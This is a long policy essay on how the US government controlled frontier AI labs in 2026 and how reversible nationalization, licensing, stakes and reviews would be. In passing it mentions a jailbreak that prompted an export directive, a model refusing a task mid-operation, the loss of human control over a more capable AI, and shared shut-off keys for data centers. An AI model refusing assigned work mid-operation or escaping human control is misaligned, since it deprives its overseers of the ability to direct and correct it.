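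The majority has a point, since a model that refuses a task mid-operation is a problem for the military whatever the reason. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by ending the contract and buying from another company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

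Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on November 20 that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the court decides, one designation is unlawful and the other remains in force. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can also use the ruling's broad reading of the 2018 law against other contractors.

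### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The government's interest had grown in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at cybersecurity and therefore at hacking.

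On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier AI models. He asked developers for 30 days of access before release, cut from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the NSA uses a classified process to assess a model's cyber abilities and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer gives the government access 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump did not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners could have a model before its public release.

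Trump's order invoked no statute, and in it he disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Ten days later, the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had no other way to be sure of complying. The two were versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a limited group.

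Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic said only that the government had cited national security authorities. The Commerce Department's main export law has been permanent since 2018, so the department probably did not need to declare an emergency or set an end date. The directive applied to people inside the United States because of the rule, described earlier, on sharing controlled technology with foreigners.

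The government's concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Officials also had a broader worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

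Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with clear and fair procedures, and complained that this directive lacked them.

The government withdrew the restrictions in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. According to DW, Anthropic was also to cooperate with the government on a protocol. So the restrictions ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling or an expiry date.

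### The wait for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still largely unavailable. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to release the model generally as soon as possible. On July 8, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light."

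No public order required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best products in one evening, so the request was hardly ordinary. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated OpenAI's case as settling whether Anthropic had received special treatment or the whole industry faced a new policy.

The GPT-5.6 case makes it harder to attribute the June 12 directive to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which it had been fighting in court since March. OpenAI also had to wait, though it was on much better terms with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

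### A secret framework and a public accord

The June 2 order also called for a voluntary framework to govern these reviews. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government would not publish it. On September 9, a group of organizations asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to provide information about the framework.

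The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and some questions might help an attacker. It has a weaker case for keeping secret how long a review takes, who conducts it and how to appeal a decision. Without those details, a small company cannot tell what it has to do, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competitors alike.

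The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and only two pages long. (Super intelligence is the administration's term for AI.) Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior, during both training and use;
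- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and compared it to a constitution, but also said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

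The accord had no deadlines at first. Trump's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then.

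Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before any outsider had checked a single model. The accord is still more than a statement of good intentions, because a missed date would be easy to notice.

### Government shares and nationalization

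In 2026 there were talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI. The Trump administration had set a precedent in August 2025 by taking about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the company was already due to receive. Senator Bernie Sanders, who opposes Trump on most subjects, supported exchanging such grants for shares because he thought taxpayers deserved a return when chip companies profited from public money.

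A 5 percent stake would give the government a share of any dividends and of any rise in OpenAI's value. It would not by itself let officials decide when the company releases a model, a decision they had already influenced in June by making a request. Ownership could also conflict with control over releases, because the government would lose money by delaying OpenAI's products and might gain by delaying a competitor's.

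The argument for full public control is mostly about security and power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that superintelligent AI should be under a government chain of command rather than a company's chief executive. He expected a government project to take charge by 2027 or 2028. Another argument is that if AI replaces a great deal of paid work, its owners will receive much of the income that workers used to earn, and public ownership would spread it more widely. In the oil studies discussed earlier, governments were more likely to nationalize when prices were high, and very large AI profits could create similar pressure.

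Opponents usually emphasize competition. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies in November 2025, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would take the place of any that failed. The same argument counts against nationalizing one of them, and merging them all into a state project would end the competition it depends on. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has long argued that people should be free to try out new technology without official permission, and that licensing tends to protect established firms.

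The British record gives the competition argument some support, since privatized firms improved most where they faced competitors. It is much weaker evidence about security, because a telephone company has few secrets of military value to a foreign country. The events of June weaken the case for nationalization in one respect, because the government removed a model from the market without owning any of the company. They also show that private ownership does little to protect a company from needing government permission.

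### How well the ratchet fits

The table lists the main measures of 2026 and their status in early December.

| Measure | Authority | Began | Ended | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain designation | Two procurement laws | March 3 | Ruled unlawful under one law on August 27 | Designation under the other law |
| Order on early access | Presidential order, with no statute invoked | June 2 | Still in force | Request for 30 days of access |
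| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | June 12 | Lifted by the Commerce Department on June 30 | Power to do the same again |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | June 26 | Cleared on July 8 | Example of waiting for approval |
| Review framework | The June 2 order | Early August | Still in force | Unpublished terms |
| White House accord | Companies' promises | September 29 | Still in force | Deadlines in December and January |

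Both restrictions on releasing a model ended within three weeks, so their retained share is zero. The supply chain designation has lasted more than nine months. The theories of lock-in may explain the difference. The June directive took a product away from a very large number of people and from businesses that had built software on it, and other labs had reason to fear they would be next. The designation keeps one supplier out of one customer's business, and the official who imposed it welcomed the ruling that let him keep it.

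The review procedures have outlasted the restrictions, which looks like a small ratchet effect. OpenAI was still waiting for clearance eight days after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic, and the August framework then gave the reviews a more permanent form.

But two of Higgs's conditions are still in doubt. Some of the increase may be ordinary growth, since early testing was already spreading before June. Only the waiting was clearly new, because the earlier agreements let officials test a model but gave them no say over its release. It is also too soon to know whether the change will last until the next crisis.

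The result also depends on whether one measures laws in force or what companies do before releasing a model. Company practice changed a great deal, but these measures gave the government no new statutory power apart from the broad reading of the 2018 procurement law.

The public demand for action that Higgs puts at the start of the sequence was present by the autumn. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. The poll does not show that respondents wanted this form of control, which most of them had no way of examining.

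### Licensing or bargaining

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that AI firms now wait for government approval before releasing a model, although no law requires a permit. No single measure amounts to a license, but the government has removed one company's models, approved another's, and kept the terms of its reviews secret. The think tank, which is usually critical of Trump, fears that a president could use this system to favor allies, for example through early access for one party's national committee before an election.

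The other reading is that the administration has been improvising. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described an ad hoc system of deals and interventions that had few published standards and depended heavily on which officials were involved. The Treasury secretary and the national cyber director, for example, disagreed about how to respond to AI. Just Security's article similarly treated the June order as part of a general preference for executive discretion, and warned at the time that the order "may come to nothing."

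These readings share most of the facts and differ mainly in what they imply about the future. A licensing system would normally have rules, staff and experienced applicants that could keep it going under another president, while bargains would depend on the people who made them. Trump's revocation of Biden's order shows how quickly a new president can end controls of this kind.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the period between June 12 and July 8, when two leading developers could not fully release their best models until officials agreed. The evidence after that is thinner, because when a company releases a model later than expected, outsiders cannot tell whether it was waiting for the government or had not finished the work.

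A new administration might also decide to keep the practice. The Center for American Progress accepts that another president might have acted against Mythos in much the same way, and thinks the executive may need a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. The largest companies may want to keep the practice too. Just Security's article argues that they gain from being trusted partners while smaller competitors struggle to catch up, which would make them the sort of client firms that help make a control hard to remove. An official who abolished the reviews would also risk being blamed for the next serious incident.

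Congress could settle the matter by law. On the day of the June order, a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), included a title on governing frontier AI. Members later introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The Center wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction. Such a law would make the practice fairer and easier to challenge, but it would probably also make the practice last longer, because a later president could not end it alone.

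All of these measures date from a single year, in one country and under one president. Two of them applied to a company already in a dispute with the government, and the most important framework is secret. The next scheduled change of president, in January 2029, will be the first real test of whether the practice can continue after the people who started it leave office.

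## How reversible each form of control over AI labs would be

No government has yet seized a frontier AI lab, so nobody knows from experience how easily it could give one back. The earlier cases do suggest what to ask. Five questions seem to matter most:

- Who must act to end the control? Price controls lapsed in 1953 because Congress did not renew them, but ending a declared emergency against a president's wishes takes two thirds of both houses.
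- Does the owner keep title? The American railroad companies did, so they could sue for their property and lobby for its return.
- Can the company recover its staff, computing power and models? Railtrack's successor got the track but not many of the engineers who knew it.
- Do rival labs survive? They keep skills in private hands and give a later government somebody to sell to.
- Who gains from keeping the control? Railroad workers had done well under federal operation and wanted more of it, while telegraph workers had not and wanted it to end.

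The table applies these tests to twelve forms of control. The ratings are rough judgments about American law and politics, and each is for a case where the government uses only that form.

| Form of control | Who must act to end it | Who holds title | What is hard to recover | Rival labs | Who gains from keeping it | Ease of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | The company | Owner | Nothing | Survive | Auditors, and officials who get credit for the promises | Very easy |
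| Pre-release review by presidential order | A president | Owner | Months of sales | Survive, but small ones may struggle | Reviewers, and companies with early access | Fairly easy |
| Statutory licensing | Congress, with the president or by two thirds | Owner | Little | Large ones survive | The licensing agency and existing license holders | Hard |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department for one restriction, Congress for the power | Owner | Foreign customers and staff | Survive | Security agencies | Easy to lift, hard to abolish |
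| Compulsory orders | Nobody, once the company has filled the order | Owner | Computing time | Survive unless the state takes most chips | Agencies that get priority | Easy if small |
| Procurement pressure | The department, the company or a court | Owner | Civilian customers, if the company neglected them | Survive | The department and competing suppliers | Fairly easy |
| Minority stake | The Treasury, or Congress if a law created the stake | Shared | Little | Survive | Taxpayers, or citizens who receive dividends | Easy unless citizens receive dividends |
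| Golden share | The agency that holds it | Owner | Little | Survive | Officials, and managers who fear a takeover | Hard without an end date |
| Temporary operation | The president or Congress, unless the law sets a date | Owner | Staff and the value of models | Survive if the state takes only one lab | Officials and military users | Harder each month |
| Full ownership | A government that wants to sell | State | Staff, models and sometimes the company itself | May survive | Public employees and users of subsidized services | Hard |
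| Single merged project | Congress, which would have to create new companies | State | Almost everything | Disappear | The project's leaders and whoever directs them | Very hard |
| Classification | Every agency with an interest in the secret | Owner, with limited use | Freedom to publish, hire and change jobs | Survive if their staff get clearances | Security agencies and cleared companies | Very hard |

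### Promises, reviews and licenses

A company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time, but the government can also replace it with stronger control. The railroads' voluntary War Board of 1917 ended when the government took over the lines. People could see freight cars piling up at the ports, but outsiders can't easily see whether an AI lab's internal controls work. A voluntary arrangement for AI might therefore seem adequate until a serious accident.

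The closest precedent for pre-release review is Joe Biden's 2023 reporting order. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But Biden's order only required information, while a review can delay a product and gives selected companies early access to it, so more people gain from keeping reviews. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation, whether or not any rule requires them. Companies might therefore go on consulting officials for years after a president revokes a review order.

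Nuclear power is the best comparison for licensing by statute. Private reactors have needed a federal license since Congress first allowed them in 1954. Because that license replaced a government monopoly, it gave companies more freedom, while an AI license would take away freedom they already have. Reactors are also easier to monitor because they are large buildings at known addresses. A finished model is a set of files, so a licensing agency would probably have to watch chips and data centers instead. Reactors are still dangerous, so the fact that their licensing has lasted doesn't show it was a mistake.

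Export controls on models resemble the old limits on encryption, which the Commerce Department loosened without a new law after they cost American companies sales. Similar pressure exists for AI. The Cairo Review warns that the more Washington intervenes in releases, the more attractive open models become, particularly Chinese ones. But unlike an encryption program, a model may be out of date if its maker has to wait a year for permission to export it.

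### Orders and contracts

A compulsory order ends when the company has filled it, so the main question is how large it is. An order for a few weeks of computing time would do little lasting harm. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act also gives the president some power over how scarce materials and services are distributed. Read literally, the act might let the government take so many AI chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalizing any company. (Whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.)

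The War Production Board restricted civilian production in much the same way during the Second World War. After the war, manufacturers could buy metal again and make roughly the same goods as before. A lab that had gone without new chips would return to a different market, because the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that growth continued, a lab with just enough computing power for a frontier training run today would, after two years without new chips, have one twenty-fifth of what such a run then used.

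Procurement pressure works only as long as a company wants to sell to the state. The American arms industry shows how strong this pressure can be. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the government usually owns no part of firms like Lockheed Martin but controls them closely. It is their main customer, places staff in their plants, and decides who gets a clearance. Arms makers have few other buyers, whereas the leading AI labs have very large civilian businesses and could, for now, survive losing a government contract. They would be less free if they came to rely on the government for chips, electricity or most of their revenue.

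### Shares

A minority stake in an AI company looks easy to reverse if the shares are listed and the government wants to sell. The British government kept 49.8 percent of BT in 1984 and, with ministers wanting to sell, sold nearly all of it within nine years. Some of the American proposals, however, are for lasting public ownership.

The proposed government stakes differ greatly in size. Sam Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a government investment fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of the largest AI firms' stock, paid in shares to a fund, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund would have votes and board seats and would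 pay dividends to ordinary Americans. Sanders has written that the government could use the stake to block decisions that might harm Americans, according to Ma (2026).

Who receives the dividends would probably affect reversibility more than the size of the government's stake. Social Security has lasted partly because its recipients defend it, and a yearly AI payment to the public could create the same kind of support for keeping the stake. If the dividends went to the Treasury instead, few people would notice if the government sold the stake.

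Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including some golden shares. The administration acquired them after January 2025, so it is too early to tell how American stakes of this kind end.

The British and French golden shares suggest that how long such a share lasts depends on how it is drafted. Most of the golden shares Britain still held in 1998 had no time limit, while the right attached to the French share expired after five years. Many of these shares protected a firm against a takeover, which might never be attempted. A golden share in an AI lab could cover every model release, so officials might use it several times a year and the lab would have to plan around their decisions.

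### Operation, ownership and secrecy

A government that temporarily operates a company can later return it to its owners, as with the railroads, or nationalize it, as with British Steel. A profitable lab whose investors wanted it back would be more like the railroads, while a lab the government had rescued from bankruptcy would be more like British Steel, because it would have no solvent owner to take it back.

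France's nationalizations of 1982 are the most encouraging precedent for reversing full state ownership. Saint-Gobain remained an ordinary company under commercial law, and the state sold it after four years. Some current proposals for AI labs would leave no company to sell. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two firms into public agencies if they fail in the financial markets. Their research would go to something like a national laboratory, and their data centers would become local or regional utilities. To reverse this, a later government would first have to reassemble a business from these parts.

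Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the companies and pay their owners practically nothing. Seizure might be less permanent than a purchase, even though it looks like the most permanent option. French shareholders accepted tradable bonds and had no further claim on their firms. American owners who received practically nothing would have strong reason to sue, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

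A single merged project would be harder to undo than the nationalization of one lab. Britain merged its steel companies and later had only one to sell. Model weights would be easier to divide than steelworks, since each successor company could receive a complete copy, but staff and chips would have to be split between them. Buyers could also judge what British Steel was worth by comparing it with foreign competitors. If the government had banned all other frontier AI development, investors would have no comparable company.

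Congress partly reversed nuclear secrecy in 1954 by opening up data on civil reactors while keeping weapons data secret. A general-purpose AI model would be hard to divide this way, because the same weights may be used both to write accounting software and to find weaknesses in a bank's network.

### A lab run by the state for two years

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the government takes over a lab with 1,000 researchers and one leading model, runs it for two years, and then returns every share, building and chip. If 20 percent of the researchers leave each year and nobody replaces them, 640 remain when the lab is returned. If the model loses half its commercial value every six months, it is then worth one sixteenth of its value at the takeover.

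Neither assumption is extreme. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire for the share of recent hires still with their employer two years later: 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Meta lost recent hires as fast as the imaginary lab loses staff, without a government takeover.

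Private labs also hire. The firm Zeki Data estimates that DeepMind now adds about two researchers and engineers for each one who leaves (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The ratio in 2025 was 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. If the lab in the example hired two people for each departure, it would have 1,440 researchers after two years instead of 640. A state-run lab that could not recruit would therefore fall behind even if it kept most of its existing staff.

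Recruiting might be difficult. Schneier and Sanders would align pay with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Secrecy could also put people off. Nolan notes that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, although rivals were also offering more money and the prospect of shares in companies about to go public. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, have left.

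One sixteenth may overstate how much of the model's value the owner would get back after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it cost to reach a given score on several benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, compared with a factor of four if it had halved every six months. If a model's value fell as fast as these prices, the owner would get back between one twenty-fifth and one hundredth of it. Value may fall more slowly than price, because a lab's own costs fall too and people find new uses for cheaper models. But Epoch AI has found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, so customers would have little reason to pay much for a two-year-old model.

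This assumes that the lab produced nothing new that its owner could sell. But a government would probably keep the lab training models. Even after the government returned title to the lab, the owner's position would depend on who owned those models and whether the government had classified them.

When the US government returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, the track could still carry freight as it had in 1917, though the companies argued with the government about how well it had maintained the line. An AI lab could lose most of its business under state control, even if the government returned every machine in perfect order.

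The railroads' rent formula, based on average income over three earlier years, would not work either. According to Lichtenberg, OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, while Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter and its annualized revenue had grown 47-fold since early 2025. Both companies would probably have had a negative three-year average, so under the formula the government would have paid no rent for two of the most valuable private companies in the world.

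### Proposals for how to control advanced AI

Much recent writing about state control concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. The main proposals differ on how many AGI projects there should be, who should own them, and whether the arrangement should be temporary.

#### Gradual control

Some expect the United States to leave the labs in private hands and add controls one at a time, an approach usually called soft nationalization. The Cairo Review describes three stages. The government first gets information about models and computing power, then sets conditions on training and release, and then brings labs into classified work with priority access to chips and electricity. The government would take over a lab only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. This forecast seems plausible because a full takeover would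 raise difficult questions about compensation and constitutional law, and the government could meet most of its security aims without one.

Gradual control may be harder to reverse than the table suggests. The owner keeps title at every stage, but the controls can reinforce one another. Suppose a lab's staff hold clearances, its chips arrive through government priority orders, and the military is its largest customer. Ending any one of these would not make the lab independent, and ending all of them at once might bankrupt it. The article also predicts that each dispute will build pressure for new powers, which is close to Higgs's account of how a crisis expands government.

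#### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs merging all Western AGI development into one project. A merger could reduce racing between American companies and might make the models easier to protect from theft. But it might also lead China to speed up and try harder to steal them. The paper's best guess, given as very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

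If AI labs were merged into a single project, it could have safeguards, such as letting many companies sell access to its models. But Forethought observes that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival," so the government could go back on them. Without rivals, the project could stop selling to the public once the rules changed, while a company facing competition would have to keep selling. The safeguards could therefore be much easier to undo than the merger.

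#### Open investment

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to defend the companies' property rights. Bostrom also suggests placing data centers in several countries to make seizure physically harder.

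One of his technical ideas is a shared shut-off system, in which several countries hold keys and a data center runs only while it receives enough signed messages from them. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the machines would keep running if five countries refused but stop if a sixth did, so no single country could shut the project down.

Nigel Lawson hoped that wide share ownership would protect Britain's privatizations, but the evidence that it did is weak. Bostrom relies less on small investors than on political and economic elites and foreign states, who have more power to resist. His proposal is mainly a way to prevent state control, though, so it would also hinder a government that had to take over a lab to stop a disaster. In the version with a single company, the government would also help suppress the company's competitors, so that version would fail the test of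 whether rivals survive.

#### An interim project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the more extreme possibility that, if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to amount to a world government. If this is a serious possibility, it strengthens the case for a project that several democratic governments run under explicitly temporary terms, since people would be better placed to design permanent terms later.

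A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty modeled on Intelsat, the satellite organization. Permanent arrangements would have to replace the interim ones within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The leaders of all the founding members would be able to shut down the data centers, and each member would hold part of the encrypted weights. (The note presents these details as a basis for discussion and expects many of them to be wrong.)

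With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could block any major decision by itself, but the second requirement exists so that it could not make one alone.

The deadline would require the members to agree on new terms, but it would not end the project. Intelsat's members replaced their interim terms in 1973, and governments continued to own the organization until 2001. The deadline could also come too late. In Forethought's scenario, superintelligence arrives soon after AGI, and the project might be strong enough to ignore a treaty well before five years had passed. The paper says that handing power back would then be "the project's choice."

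### A government that needs less cooperation

In the historical cases, governments gave up control partly because they depended on other people. The Railroad Administration needed money from Congress, for example, and Harry Truman obeyed the Supreme Court when it ruled against his seizure of the steel mills. A government with very capable AI might need fewer taxpayers, workers, soldiers and police officers. Bostrom notes that AGI could automate much of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, which could make coups easier. If so, state control would be harder to reverse in future than it was in any of these cases.

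I think this is the most serious objection to drawing lessons from railroads and telephones, but it applies mainly to systems well beyond today's. Governments still depend on private engineers to build and run frontier models, and on foreign companies for the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. A company with such powerful AI would also need less cooperation from others, so the objection does not show that private control is safer. Forethought argues that a government could at least monitor a company and take it over by force, but nobody inside the country could do the same to a government project.

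The best reply is to spread control before any one body becomes that powerful. Bostrom's open investment model gives the company and the government what he calls a "dual veto," so neither can act freely without the other. Rival labs would also help, because they would have the expertise to notice abuse and comparable systems to resist it. Shared keys could add an outside check.

None of these measures is certain to work. A government that controls the land under a data center can send soldiers and engineers to remove the locks, so the keys help only if removing the locks takes longer than other countries need to respond. The government could also merge the rival labs. Still, each measure means that more people would have to agree before a temporary control became permanent, and each is easier to set up while the government still needs those people.

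### The case against easy reversal

Some controls perhaps ought to be hard to end. If people lose control of an AI more capable than they are, they may never regain it, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues, so there may be no second chance to get the policy right. A review that a president can quickly cancel offers little protection against a danger that grows over many years. Companies may also spend less on complying with a requirement they expect to end. And a law can expire at a bad moment, as the Defense Production Act did during the 1991 war against Iraq, although an older law filled part of the gap.

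Keeping an unnecessary control wastes money and delays useful products until somebody repeals it, but ending a necessary one might do harm that no later law could repair. A related reason Forethought gives for at least a temporary monopoly on AGI is that a developer without close rivals could slow down at a dangerous point, and even a few months might be very valuable.

But the state can also cause permanent harm. The 2024 Forethought paper warns that a single project could lead to a lasting dictatorship, which would be no easier to repair. Claims of exceptional danger are also common. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a good reason to have someone regularly check the claim that AI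 is exceptionally dangerous, though it does not show that the claim is wrong.

The argument for lasting control is much stronger for safety rules than for government operation of a lab. A ban on releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons could reasonably last as long as such models are dangerous, but that would not by itself justify letting the officials who enforce the ban run the lab for that long. A government could make a few safety rules hard to repeal and still set a short limit on how long it can run any company.

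A legislature could also write a control so that it narrows when it expires, as the Patriot Act's rule on business records did in 2020. For example, a licensing law for AI labs could be reduced at expiry to a duty to report dangerous capabilities.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to be able to stop development, which is a different kind of reversibility from returning a lab to its owners. Under this proposal, the project's leaders could abandon the race if the evidence shows that they cannot build AGI safely, and a board with legal authority from Congress would approve each major step. A government could return a lab and still leave the world with a dangerous model, or stop a dangerous program and keep the lab.

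### Terms that would make return easier

If a government did take over a lab for a limited time, the earlier cases suggest several terms that it should set at the start, while the owners and Congress still have some bargaining power:

- An end date that only a fresh vote can extend. The price controls of 1950 ended in this way. The vote should concern the lab alone, since Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 2026 inside a package that also funded the government. The law should also forbid officials to continue the control under another statute, as presidents did when the export law expired.
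- Separate accounts. These helped the American railroads to resume business, while poor accounts made BT harder to break up. A lab's accounts should show who paid for each training run and who will own the resulting model.
- An inventory on the first day. The lack of one in 1917 led to the railroads' long dispute over maintenance. An inventory of a lab would cover its chips, code, data, contracts and staff. A court could also hold a sealed copy of the model weights, which would cost very little, although the copy would lose value like any other old model.
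- Publication rules. Britain went on hiding its discovery of public-key cryptography long after outsiders had published the idea. A rule could end the secrecy of a method automatically once somebody else publishes it. Staff should also be free to use general skills and unclassified methods in their next jobs, or few good researchers will want to join.
- Surviving competitors. The National Science Foundation shut down its internet backbone only after private ones could carry the traffic. A government that took over one lab could leave the others alone and promise not to take their chips. Some of the seized lab's researchers would then leave for its rivals. Fortune (2025) reports that engineers at OpenAI were already eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as the reverse. That would make the lab itself harder to restore, but the skills would stay in private hands, and customers would not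 have to depend on the state while they waited.
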